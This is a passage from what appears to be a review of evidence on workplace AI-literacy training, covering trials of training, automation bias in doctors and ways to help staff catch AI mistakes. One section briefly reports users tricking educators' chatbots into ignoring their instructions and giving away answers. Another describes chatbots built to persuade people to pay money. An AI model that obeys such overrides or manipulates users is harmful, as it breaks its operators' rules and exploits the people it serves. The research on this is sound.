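The 7.85 follows from the chosen 80% and 5%. The bracket reflects how much individual results vary, and 0.10 is the difference the company hopes to find. Because that difference is squared, detecting a smaller one takes many more people. A fall from 30% to 25% would require about 1,250 people per group.

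Randomising teams instead of individuals raises the number of people needed, because people who work together tend to resemble each other and each extra colleague adds less information. If the correlation within teams is 0.05 and teams have ten members, the company needs 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.45 times as many people, or about 420 per group. At the 60% annual turnover estimated for contact centres, about a fifth of those people would leave within three months.

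| Design | People per group | If a fifth leave |
|---|---|---|
| One planted error each, people randomised individually | 290 | 360 |
| One planted error each, teams of ten | 420 | 525 |
| Five planted errors each, teams of ten | 260 | 325 |

The last row assumes that a person who misses one error is fairly likely to miss another, with a correlation of 0.3. Planting ten errors would only reduce the 260 to about 240, and staff would start looking out for them.

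The invented hotel company has 115 people who use the drafting tool, or about 57 per group. If 17 of the untrained and 12 of the trained missed an error, the difference would be nine percentage points, give or take 16, so the course might have helped a lot or done slight harm. The company should still plant errors to find out which mistakes staff overlook and what the next briefing should cover. To learn whether the course works, it would have to run a trial with other hotels. A training vendor with hundreds of clients is better placed to do that than any one hotel company.

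### Why there is so little published evidence

Velasco and colleagues give three reasons for the lack of published evidence that any AI literacy programme does what Article 4 asks.

Employers' focus on productivity and the lack of any quality check on courses also discourage people from looking for evidence. A firm that wants its staff to write emails faster will measure how fast they write them. A vendor that ran the trial described above would risk publishing a poor result, which its competitors could avoid by not running one.

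The third reason is measurement, for which the brief relies on Lintner's review, whose search ended in June 2024. Newer tests for adults have weakened the argument somewhat, though the Navy study suggests that a sound general test can still be unsuitable for a particular job.

The brief is probably right that such evidence is missing, but this is a narrow claim. No study could have shown that a programme reached the level in Article 4, because the article never defined it, and the amended version sets no level. Researchers have run experiments on particular skills, such as catching wrong AI advice, and some of these experiments found that training helped. But no test connects such skills to the Article 4 duty. Velasco and colleagues want governments to commission one with industry, training providers and researchers. Meanwhile, a buyer can ask a vendor how many people started its course,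 how many took a test three months later, and how many planted errors those people missed compared with people who had not yet taken the course.

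## Whether training changes how much and how well staff use AI

People with the same AI tool vary widely in how much they use it. Chatterji and colleagues found that use of ChatGPT varied between firms, between jobs and with seniority. Employers hope that training will encourage the slower users to use AI more and make everyone better at it. Researchers have tested this with programmes lasting from ten minutes to ten weeks, and one team has looked for effects of training in a large firm's records.

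### Ten minutes of training for a law exam

Chen and Bao (2026), in *Training for Technology*, randomly assigned 164 law students to three groups for an exam on spotting the legal issues in a case. One group had no AI, another had optional access to a language model, and the third had optional access plus about ten minutes of training. Of the students with access, 41% of the trained group used the model, compared with 26% of the untrained group. The trained group also scored 0.27 grade points higher than the untrained group, about a third of a letter grade. If the training had no effect, a gap that large would occur less than 3% of the time.

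According to a vendor's summary of *Training for Technology*, access to AI without training did not improve students' marks. The average mark was 2.29 for students without AI, 2.25 for those with untrained access and 2.52 for those with training. For an employer that already has the tool, the relevant comparison is between trained and untrained access, a gain of 0.27. An employer still deciding whether to buy it would compare the trained students with those who had no AI, a gain of 0.23.

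Training could have raised marks by persuading more students to use AI, or by teaching students who would have used it anyway to get more out of it. The marks alone can't separate these effects, because nobody knows which of the trained students would have used AI without the training. Chen and Bao used principal stratification, which here divides students into those who would use AI with or without training, those who would use it only after training, and those who would never use it. The rise in use from 26% to 41% suggests that about 15% of students needed the training to start. By the method's best estimates, most of the gain in marks came from these students and little from better use by those who would have used AI anyway, but the margins of error are wide.

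The size of the gain is another reason for caution. If it came entirely from the 15% whom the training persuaded to use AI, each of them would have gained 0.27 ÷ 0.15 = 1.8 grade points, nearly two letter grades. That is a lot to expect when access without training did not help the average student. Either luck inflated the 0.27, or the ten-minute training also helped students who would have used AI anyway. There is a hint of the second explanation in PulseAugur's *GenAI training boosts legal analysis productivity*, a machine-written summary of a later version of the paper, which reports that trained students stated the applicable rules accurately while untrained access led to more errors.

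The experiment is also small, with about 55 students in each group, so the increase amounts to roughly eight more people using the tool. It covered only one exam, so it doesn't show whether they were still using the tool a month later. Still, ten minutes of training seems to be enough to get hesitant people started. It would do much less to increase use by a receptionist who already pastes every guest's email into a chatbot.

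### A training day at Gap Inc.

In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of instruction on 388 office staff at an AI training day held by the clothing retailer Gap Inc. The researchers all work for Microsoft, which makes Copilot, the assistant every participant had. They put the employees in 194 pairs and randomly assigned half the pairs to a morning session and half to an afternoon session.

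Each pair had thirty minutes to write a one-page plan for adopting AI in its part of the business. The morning pairs worked however they liked, while the afternoon pairs had to discuss the plan by video call and have Copilot write the first draft from the transcript. A careful employer might well include such a procedure in its policy.

| | Morning: free choice of method | Afternoon: compulsory joint method |
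|---|---|---|
| Pairs that started | 97 | 97 |
| Pairs that produced a plan | 93 | 71 |
| Average score out of 22 | 15.6 | 10.7 |
| Average length in words | 740 | 454 |

Technical trouble explains part of this. The researchers could establish how 62 of the afternoon pairs worked, and 23 of these never managed to meet online. But the 22 pairs that did everything as intended averaged 12.5 points, hardly more than the 12.3 of the pairs that never met. Farach and colleagues suggest that talking and taking turns used up time, and that Copilot's drafts lacked the knowledge of the business that employees would have included themselves.

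An AI model marked the plans and tended to give longer ones higher marks. Adjusting for length reduces the gap from 5.0 points to 3.3. The task asked for one page, or about 500 words, so the morning pairs may have gained marks by writing too much. Human markers who scored a sample also preferred the morning pairs' plans, though they often disagreed with one another. Afternoon tiredness is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the gap is almost three times as large as the biggest time-of-day effects that Farach and colleagues cite from psychology. The network or the facilitators may also have been worse in the afternoon, but nobody measured either. The compulsory method probably did harm at Gap, but how much is uncertain.

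The researchers then trained everyone again, this time to answer concerns about AI's effects on privacy, jobs and energy use, a task each person did alone. The morning group learnt Copilot's features and basic prompting. The afternoon group learnt and practised treating AI as a "thought partner" or a smart intern rather than a search engine, by giving it context, asking follow-up questions and correcting it.

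Farach and colleagues had planned to compare average scores. The thought-partner group averaged 18.1 out of 20 and the standard group 17.3, a gap that chance alone would produce more than one time in five. The marking left little room for a difference, as 68% of all the documents got full marks. After seeing the scores, the researchers therefore chose to compare how many people in each group got full marks, which gave an odds ratio of 2.07.

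The share of people with full marks was 61.8% in the standard group and 77.0% in the thought-partner group, which is about a quarter higher. The average score was less than 5% higher. The odds ratio of 2.07 does not mean that the training doubled the quality of people's work, because odds compare the number of people who succeed with the number who fail. In the thought-partner group, 67 people got full marks and 20 did not, so the odds were 3.35. In the standard group, 76 did and 47 did not, so the odds were 1.62. The odds ratio is 3.35 divided by 1.62.

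Even the one-quarter increase depends on who stayed to the end. Many people left or handed nothing in, and more did so in the afternoon.

| | Standard training (morning) | Thought-partner training (afternoon) |
|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 194 | 194 |
| Documents handed in | 123 | 87 |
| Documents with full marks | 76 | 67 |
| Full marks as a share of documents | 61.8% | 77.0% |
| Full marks as a share of people assigned | 39.2% | 34.5% |

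The thought-partner group does worse if everyone who started is counted, but that comparison assumes that everyone who handed nothing in would have missed full marks. Farach and colleagues calculated how much dropout alone could distort the result, and found that the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of 10 percentage points to a rise of 31.

The timetable is also a problem, because everyone who received the thought-partner training did so in the afternoon, straight after struggling with the compulsory method. The researchers therefore cannot separate the effect of the training from that of the time of day or the earlier struggle. They argue that the afternoon group's better results on the individual task count against a general afternoon slump, but dropout could also explain those results, which weakens the argument. The afternoon group also became keener to experiment with AI over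 the session. However, it had started the individual task with lower opinions of AI than the morning group, and Farach and colleagues think it was mostly recovering from its earlier frustration.

Both groups received a day of training, so the experiment can't show whether that is better than none. Its most useful lesson for employers is to pilot a compulsory way of working with AI on a few teams before requiring it of everyone.

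### Three days of self-study with ChatGPT

Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineers, to spend at least three hours a day for three days teaching themselves how language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, while the others could use anything except a language model. The ChatGPT users averaged 56% in the final exam and the others 48%, but the comparison is less secure because 20 of the others dropped out, compared with nine ChatGPT users.

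Anand and Idan found that the students who gained most from ChatGPT were good at handling AI, meaning that they could ask precise questions, filter and check the answers, and keep refining. Neither students' grades nor what they already knew predicted who gained most. Beginners who were good at handling AI did especially well, gaining much more than other beginners.

Anand and Idan conclude that firms should give staff short training in handling AI, but none of the groups they studied received it. They tested three other kinds of help for beginners using ChatGPT. Some beginners received a map of the topics to study, in a recommended order, and averaged 45%, compared with 38% for beginners without it. The map seemed to help most where people were weakest at handling AI, but this result fell just short of statistical significance. Others had to study for an extra hour a day and did no better,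 averaging 37%. A third group could study together, but Anand and Idan report no separate result for it.

It is also unclear how Anand and Idan assessed skill in handling AI, their central measure. They list it among the things students rated themselves on in a survey, but elsewhere they write that they inferred it from behaviour and that students never rated themselves on it. If it was a self-rating, the finding might only mean that people who feel confident with ChatGPT learn more from it.

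A workplace study supports the idea that knowing about AI differs from working well with it. McCombs School of Business' *Shaping Early-Career Success in the Age of AI* describes how 523 early-career professionals at the audit and consulting firm KPMG used AI agents on workplace tasks. According to HR Dive, those who fell behind scored as high on critical thinking, subject knowledge and AI literacy as those who pulled ahead, but they tended to pursue irrelevant issues or steer the AI in the wrong direction. An employer that uses a quiz to decide who needs help would miss these people, and would do better to watch them work.

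The topic map suggests that the hotel could try a cheap card beside the screen, listing the steps for a refund email: attach the booking terms, ask for a draft, check the amounts and dates, then send. Nobody has tested such a card on receptionists, but showing people the steps seems more likely to help than telling them to practise for longer.

### Ten weeks of looking for uses

These experiments all gave people a task and studied how they did it with AI. *Mapping AI into Production*, by Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning (2026), is instead about deciding which tasks to use AI for. The researchers worked with 515 fast-growing startups. Every firm received access to leading AI models, credit to spend on them and technical training, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. A randomly chosen group also studied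 cases of companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

Over the ten-week programme, firms that studied the cases found 44% more uses for AI than the other firms, mostly in product development and strategy. They also completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers and had 1.9 times the revenue. Both groups had the same tools and technical lessons, so the differences come from the cases. One startup automated its whole process for pricing bids, including the compliance checks, without hiring technical staff, and went from no revenue to $40,000.

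A typical firm should not expect its revenue to double, because the gains were largest among the top tenth of firms. For example, if nine firms earn €1,000 each and a tenth earns €11,000, their average revenue is €2,000. If only the tenth firm improves, to €29,000, the average rises to €3,800, which is 1.9 times as much, although the other nine are no better off. The real pattern was less extreme than this invented one.

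Unlike a startup founder, who can redesign the company in a week, a receptionist can't change how the hotel takes bookings. Case studies would therefore be wasted on most of the hotel company's 115 users of the drafting tool. An afternoon of them could be worthwhile for its 25 managers, who might discover that the refund emails exist because the cancellation terms are hard to find on the website.

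### Eight months of ordinary office work

The most realistic and most discouraging evidence comes from *Sophistication in GenAI Use* (Hallman, Kowaleski and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 713,564 prompts, with the AI's replies, from nearly 4,000 back-office employees of a large firm over eight months in 2025. Senior staff used AI in more sophisticated ways than juniors, as did people in strategy, digital innovation and project management. Employees' use did not become more sophisticated over the eight months, and formal AI training brought no lasting improvement.

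The team's earlier study of KPMG's back office, McCombs School of Business' *Behaviors Behind High‑Impact AI Use*, lists four signals of sophisticated use: how often people return to AI, how persistently they refine its output, how ambitious their first requests are, and how deliberately they choose between tools or models. The researchers used AI models to look for these behaviours in more than 1.4 million prompts from 2,500 employees. Nearly 90% of the employees used AI regularly, but only about 5% did so in a highly sophisticated way.

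These signals describe how someone works with AI, so a person can score well and still send a wrong answer. They also favour complex work. A receptionist who attaches the booking terms, asks for a two-line reply and checks it carefully is doing what the hotel wants, but would look unsophisticated. Some of the training at the large firm may have made people more careful in ways that did not raise their scores.

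The finding about training comes from records of ordinary work, which can't show what the same people would have done without the course. A comparison can make a course look worse than it is if a firm sends its weakest users, or better if only enthusiasts sign up. But the records cover thousands of people doing their normal jobs for months, so they can reveal whether a change lasts, which a single exam or training day can't. Farach and colleagues cite a review of research on training transfer which found that short courses often change attitudes immediately, but that the change fades unless something reinforces it. The result at the large firm fits that pattern.

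The same researchers, Hallman, Kowaleski and colleagues, were more hopeful in March 2026. In *Generative AI and Accounting* they described sophisticated use as a set of teachable behaviours that a firm can spread across its workforce. By August they were writing that such use can be difficult to change. One of them is a KPMG principal, and KPMG still presents the earlier findings as a road map for companies. The two positions are compatible, since people may be able to learn a behaviour that the usual courses fail to teach. But the researchers called the behaviours teachable after comparing good users with ordinary ones, while their later study looked at what happened after people were taught.

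### A trial with 10,000 bank employees

A much larger trial, *Moving Laggards* (Alfaro, 2026), could settle some of this. It involves about 10,000 employees at one of the largest banks in Europe, and its investigators include staff of the bank BBVA and of OpenAI. A computer assigns each employee at random to one of four equal groups, which receive short specialised training sessions, emails that encourage use and share examples, both, or neither. The training and emails were due to run from 18 May to 14 June 2026, and the trial to end on 31 October. The registry entry dates from the day the training started and contains no results.

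With 5,000 people trained and 5,000 not, the trial is large enough to detect a change of about three percentage points in the share of employees who use the tool, if about half of them already use it. Some people get only the emails, so the trial can also test whether a reminder works as well as a session. The researchers plan to check whether use continues in weeks five to eight, and whether staff just switch from Google's Gemini to OpenAI's tools.

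The main outcome, however, is the number of messages each employee sends to OpenAI's tools. An employee who needs six attempts to get a decent summary sends more messages than one who needs only one, so training that taught people to ask well could look like a failure. The registration lists quality of use as an aim, but it measures quality mostly by the range of tools and tasks, and none of its measures checks whether the work was right. The trial also assigns training to individuals rather than teams, so trained employees may pass tips to untrained colleagues.

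### Short sessions, training days or regular coaching

No experiment has compared the three formats an employer is most likely to consider, so employers have to piece together evidence from different studies. Comparing the staff time each format takes makes part of the decision easier. For the hotel company's 115 users of the drafting tool, the three formats would take the following amounts of time.

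| Format | Staff time in a year | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One ten-minute session on a single task | 19 hours | More use and better marks in one exam for law students |
| One seven-hour training day | 805 hours | No clear gain from one kind of training over another, and no comparison with no training |
| Fifteen minutes of coaching a month | 345 hours | No experiment; staff and trainers say that help close to the work is useful |

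A ten-minute session is the obvious way to introduce a tool. It should cover one task that people already do and take place on the day they get access. Bloomberg Government's *We Trained 3,000 Lawyers in Generative AI. Here's What We Learned* reports that practice on realistic documents changed behaviour far more than talk about AI transforming the profession. The trainers sell courses, but a buyer can follow this advice at no extra cost.

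The evidence for coaching is weaker than its popularity suggests. *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026) studied how a company's employees used AI to find personnel information. Interviewees said that support helped most when it came close to the time they used AI, through examples, short guidance, question sessions and a clear person to contact. But people are poor judges of whether support they found helpful changed their work. Records from the large firm show that the effects of formal training did not last there, which is a reason to try regular follow-up but does not prove that it would work.

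Coaching can also reveal faults in the documents an AI tool relies on, even if it doesn't change anyone's habits. Employees in the multinational study sometimes blamed the AI for bad answers when the cause was an outdated or badly labelled document. A supervisor who goes through three recent emails with a receptionist each month will find out if the tool still uses last year's cancellation terms. The person who maintains the terms can then correct them, which no course for receptionists could do.

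Full training days are hard to justify as a way to get people to use AI more, but they suit managers who need to work out where AI belongs in the business, as those at the startups did. Longer courses can also be worthwhile for teaching people to check drafts and protect data. Gomes reports productivity gains in two Brazilian government offices alongside a 20-hour course of this kind. The study had no untrained group for comparison, and running the course through an official school, which Gomes thinks strengthens the results, doesn't make up for that.

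A reasonable plan for the hotel company would be a ten-minute session when the drafting tool arrives, followed by monthly coaching for a randomly chosen half of the teams. If the coached teams are writing better emails after six months, the other half can have coaching too. The company should judge the quality of the emails, not the number of drafts. Once a receptionist uses the tool for most suitable emails, further sessions on using it add little, and the time should go to practising how to find its mistakes.

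## Whether training helps staff catch AI mistakes

People who know that AI makes mistakes still accept many of them. The usual name for this is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as relying too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, long before ChatGPT. Most of the recent experiments involve doctors, because researchers can check a diagnosis against a right answer. A hotel receptionist reading a confident but wrong refund rule has much the same problem as a doctor reading a confident but wrong diagnosis.

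### When wrong advice comes with a source

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions alone. After each one, they saw the answer of an AI assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links to its sources. They judged whether each source supported the assistant's answer, and could then change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 736 answers, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

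The researchers also used Schemmer and colleagues' two measures of appropriate reliance. Both depended heavily on whether the physician thought at least one source backed the assistant.

| | Physician judged a source supportive | Physician judged no source supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, assistant right: switched | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, assistant wrong: held firm | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

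Every answer came with sources, so the fall from 92% to 35% reflects how convincing the sources looked. That fall is based on only 48 decisions. The researchers also didn't assign convincing sources at random, so the questions where a wrong answer looked well supported may have been the hardest.

"Look for a source" is still a poor lesson, because someone who has learnt it will see the link, feel reassured and not open it. A source is some evidence that an answer is right, since the assistant was right on 93% of the questions where most raters found a supporting source and on 66% of the others. But *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time.

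Opening the source is not enough to catch a mistake. Chanda and colleagues had physicians rate every source, but in 15 of 23 cases the physicians still gave up a right answer for a wrong one that seemed to have support. Staff need to find the sentence that backs the claim and check that it applies to the case in front of them. Suppose the hotel's drafting tool cites the terms page for its 24-hour rule. The receptionist opens the page and finds a 24-hour rule, but it applies to restaurant tables.

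Employers can show staff the evidence next to the AI's answer, so that they don't have to click through to it. Warren and colleagues asked 208 online workers whether they would use an AI system's verdict on a factual claim, and showed them the evidence in the same window. Participants named the evidence as the most useful information they had, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the evidence less when the system also gave a written explanation, which is a reason to show receptionists the relevant paragraph of the terms without the AI's account of it. The participants' only task was to judge the AI, so staff with a queue would probably read less.

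### Doctors who had taken a 20-hour course

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and co-authors, is the most direct test of professionals who had already been trained. All 44 doctors, from several medical institutions in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour AI-literacy course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

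In the summer of 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations alongside their usual references. The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to see the recommendations unaltered. For the other 22, they inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each came from.

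| | Error-free advice | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The true gap in reasoning scores is probably between 8 and 20 points. This gap is an average over six cases, three of which were the same for everyone. If the groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the flawed cases averaged about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

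The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it. Untrained doctors might have lost 14 points or 30. The trial was registered as *Trust or Verify?* to measure how far doctors over-rely on AI, and it does that. It also shows that doctors were still far from immune to AI mistakes after 20 hours of training, nearly seven times the length of the hotel company's course.

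The comparison group also had perfect advice, so a doctor who spotted all three errors would still have had to solve those cases without help, and would probably have scored lower for that reason alone. A similar trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, suggests how much lower. Of the 58 trained doctors who finished it, those with a language model averaged 71.4% and those without one 42.6%, an adjusted gap of 27.5 points. That is almost exactly the 28 points above. The cases were probably different and the match may be a coincidence, but the flawed advice could have lowered scores both by misleading doctors and by leaving them without useful help. A third group with no AI would have helped to separate these two effects.

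The trained doctors in the same trial also seem to have made the opposite mistake of leaving much of the AI's good advice unused, since the language model working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors using it. The paper concludes that doctors need AI education, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an earlier trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' reasoning. Together, the two trials hint that training helps doctors benefit from AI, though the cases and the doctors were different.

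Knowing the subject may protect people from AI mistakes better than knowing about AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience helped a great deal, but the very experienced readers still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. This is a reason for the hotel to spend part of any AI course on the booking terms. A receptionist who knows that the limit is seven days is more likely to notice that "24 hours" is wrong.

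### A prompting overview that seems to have backfired

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, reports the best-known experiment with an untrained comparison group, run in 2023 with management consultants and GPT-4. The researchers chose one of the tasks because GPT-4 was likely to get it wrong. In that task, consultants read interview comments and financial data, then wrote a memo recommending a course of action and explaining why. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to prompt it.

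About 84% of the consultants without AI reached the right recommendation. MIT Sloan reports that the group with GPT-4 alone did 13 percentage points worse, and the group that also had the overview did 24 points worse, which puts it at about 60%. Dell'Acqua's explanation was that people would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends".

The overview taught people how to prompt the tool. It may have led them to hand over more of the task or to trust the output more, but the scores alone can't show which. The result is evidence against the common plan of teaching staff to prompt first and promising a session on accuracy later. It isn't evidence against training in checking, because the overview only covered prompting.

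*Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, looked back at the experiment when a journal formally published it in March 2026. Nobody appears to have rerun it with a newer model, and a current model may succeed at a task that GPT-4 got wrong. The newer evidence comes mostly from medicine. According to *AI Consilium*, reviews from 2026 found that clinicians with a language model outperform those without one on average for several kinds of diagnosis, though the results vary with the model and the case, and studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished. Better models don't remove the problem, because if only one draft in 500 is wrong, people have even less reason to read each one carefully, and the wrong one will look just like the rest.

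### Testing a chatbot and resisting one

Staff who build AI tools for other people have to catch the tools' mistakes before anyone else sees them. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed 87 college educators through an online course designed to take nine weeks at about four hours a week. The first two of its four modules covered AI's limits, prompt writing and how to evaluate answers. The educators then built 214 chatbots, of which 36 reached students or other users.

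The educators tested what they expected people to do. Their trial conversations covered 91% of the ordinary uses that turned up later, but only 6 of 23 adversarial ones, such as getting the bot to write an essay or tricking it into ignoring its instructions. The adversarial figure counts kinds of misuse across 14 chatbots, not individual messages, so it doesn't show how often such requests went wrong.

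The cases that educators hadn't tested led to failures, though. One common failure was a chatbot giving away the answer to an exercise, and 92% of those failures happened on chatbots whose instructions already forbade it. The educators had written the rule without trying to break it. More testing wasn't associated with fewer failures, presumably because people repeated the easy tests.

The course had no test beforehand and no comparison group, so it is impossible to tell whether these educators tested better than they would have without it. Xiao and colleagues recommend building the list of tests from what past users tried, with one test conversation for each kind of misuse. A manager checking the hotel's website chatbot would then ask when breakfast is served, and would also write as a guest who has missed the deadline, insists that someone on the phone promised a refund, and asks the bot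 to confirm it in writing.

Resisting a persuasive AI is a related skill. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had one group of people play the part of a language model. They guessed the next word, imitated example answers and picked the reply that would score highest, which are simplified versions of the stages developers use to train such systems. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI. Each of the 274 participants then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money out of them for no good reason, or steered them towards a "featured" hotel.

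The role-play group had 42% lower odds of being persuaded, but the drop in probability is smaller. If the chatbot had persuaded half of the comparison group, it would have persuaded about 37% of the role-players. If the training made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance slightly less than one time in 20. The test came straight after the lesson, so it didn't measure whether the effect lasts.

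Persuasion also fell in the charity and hotel cases, where the researchers considered the chatbot's aim ethical, so people may just have become harder to persuade of anything. Among those who paid, role-players gave more to the charity than the comparison group did ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot that asked for money and offered nothing in return ($43 against $61). This is a small sign of better judgement, but the lesson may also have changed which people paid, and the averages cover only them. None of the scenarios tested whether people notice a false statement, which is what the receptionist has to do.

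### Changing the tool or the task

Besides training staff, an employer can change when the AI's answer appears, what appears beside it, or how long people have to read it.

One option is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians and lay people deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first. This is only a partial remedy, since the dermatology physicians all wrote down their own answers before seeing the assistant's and still abandoned 15 correct ones in the cases with convincing sources. *AI Consilium* mentions a 2026 trial in which AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

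Deciding before seeing the AI's answer takes time and patience. Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, note that designs requiring this reduce over-reliance but make a tool less pleasant to use. An AI draft saves a receptionist no time if they must write a whole reply before seeing it. Writing only the decision, such as "keep the first night, ask about a waiver", would take half a minute.

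Comparing people's answers before and after they consult an AI can also serve as a classroom exercise. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* describes a pilot in which 185 medical students heard a lecture on AI's limits, ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Their rankings were more accurate the second time. The exercise shows each student which of their answers the AI changed, and a trainer could use a deliberately wrong chatbot answer to show how AI can mislead them.

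Warnings work better when they are about the answer on the screen. General warnings had weak effects in the studies of chatbots that speak for an organisation. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested case-specific warnings in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were deliberately wrong. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on tests and, for each case, a score and a traffic light that showed the average rating three language models from other families had given the recommendation.

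Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. All the physicians had already been trained, so this gain was in addition to any effect of the training. It is the best evidence so far that changing the tool can help people who are still vulnerable to AI mistakes after a course. The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure. Because the score averages cases with sound and flawed AI advice, it may also hide cases where physicians rejected good advice because the light was red.

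A second check like the traffic light works much better in an experiment where half the advice is wrong than in ordinary work. Suppose it flags 80% of wrong answers and mistakenly flags 5% of right ones.

| Per 1,000 answers | Half are wrong, as in the trial | 3% are wrong, as at the hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 400 | 24 |
| Right answers flagged by mistake | 25 | 49 |
| Share of flags that are real | 94% | 33% |
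| Wrong answers with a green light | 100 | 6 |

At the hotel, two out of three red lights would be false alarms, so staff might soon ignore them. Staff may also read the drafts marked green less carefully, and those include six real errors. Even so, checking the 73 flagged drafts for two minutes each takes about two and a half hours, compared with 33 hours for all 1,000. The checker also needs the booking terms. Without them, all three models could pass an incorrect 24-hour rule because it sounds normal.

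A colleague can be the second checker, though this costs more. They should see the guest's email and the terms before the draft, and nobody should tell them the draft "looks fine". Otherwise they may defer to the first reader as people defer to AI.

Employers could also keep planting errors after a trial ends, to keep staff alert, and tell them at once whether they caught each one. No published experiment appears to have tested this as a workplace safeguard for staff who use AI. The idea is plausible because planted errors would break up runs of correct suggestions, which can make a system seem credible. The mammogram experiment included such a run for that purpose, and radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one. However, staff who expect planted errors may start rewriting sound drafts.

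Explanations of AI output are a popular remedy, but they have a poor record. In an older experiment covered by McKnight's Senior Living, systematically biased AI predictions cut clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. With explanations the loss was 9.1 points, and the difference could be chance. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow a wrong suggestion. Bjelogrlic and colleagues cite research that explains part of this pattern, showing that an explanation reduces over-reliance when it makes checking the AI's answer easier than blindly accepting it.

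Of the possible changes, employers are least keen on giving staff more time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an online experiment in which trained pathology experts relied on AI more under time pressure, and less if they had more professional experience. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer to AI more as checking gets harder. Pinning a one-page version of the booking terms beside the screen makes checking easier and costs almost nothing. Reducing time pressure takes more staff on busy evenings, or a rule that refund emails can wait until the queue has gone.

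### What suspicion costs

Any of these measures can make people reject good advice, which they already often do. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared physicians' trust in two AI systems with the systems' actual accuracy. With the weaker system, 27% of the answers that physicians trusted were wrong, and 53% of those they distrusted were right. Physicians made fewer errors of both kinds with the other system, which showed how it had used its tools. Bjelogrlic and colleagues cite controlled studies of second-opinion systems in which ignoring correct advice did more harm than following wrong advice.

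In the dermatology figures, the assistant was right and the physician wrong in 171 decisions, and the physician did not take the advice in 61 of them. The assistant was wrong and the physician right in 48 decisions, and the physician gave up the correct answer in 17 of them. A warning that prevented all 17 of these errors would not improve overall accuracy if it also made physicians refuse 17 more pieces of good advice, about one in ten of the 171.

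Counting errors this way treats them as equally bad, which they seldom are. A receptionist who throws away a sound draft loses perhaps ten minutes, but a false promise of a refund can cost the hotel the price of a night and lead to an argument at the desk. So receptionists can reasonably be too suspicious of drafts about money, but not of every draft, because with 60 drafts a day, rewriting one sound draft in ten by hand would take about an hour.

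The hotel could therefore ask the receptionist to note a decision before reading the draft only for the 15 daily drafts about refunds, safety or contracts. At half a minute each, that would take seven and a half minutes a day. If the note differs from the draft, the receptionist would check the terms before sending anything.

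## Whether training makes staff follow rules and act honestly

A receptionist who knows how to check a draft may still paste details of a guest's illness into a private chatbot, or let a colleague believe an AI summary is the receptionist's own work. Catching mistakes takes knowledge and attention, but following the rules also depends on what staff fear and what their coworkers on the shift do, and a course may not change either.

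### What staff do now

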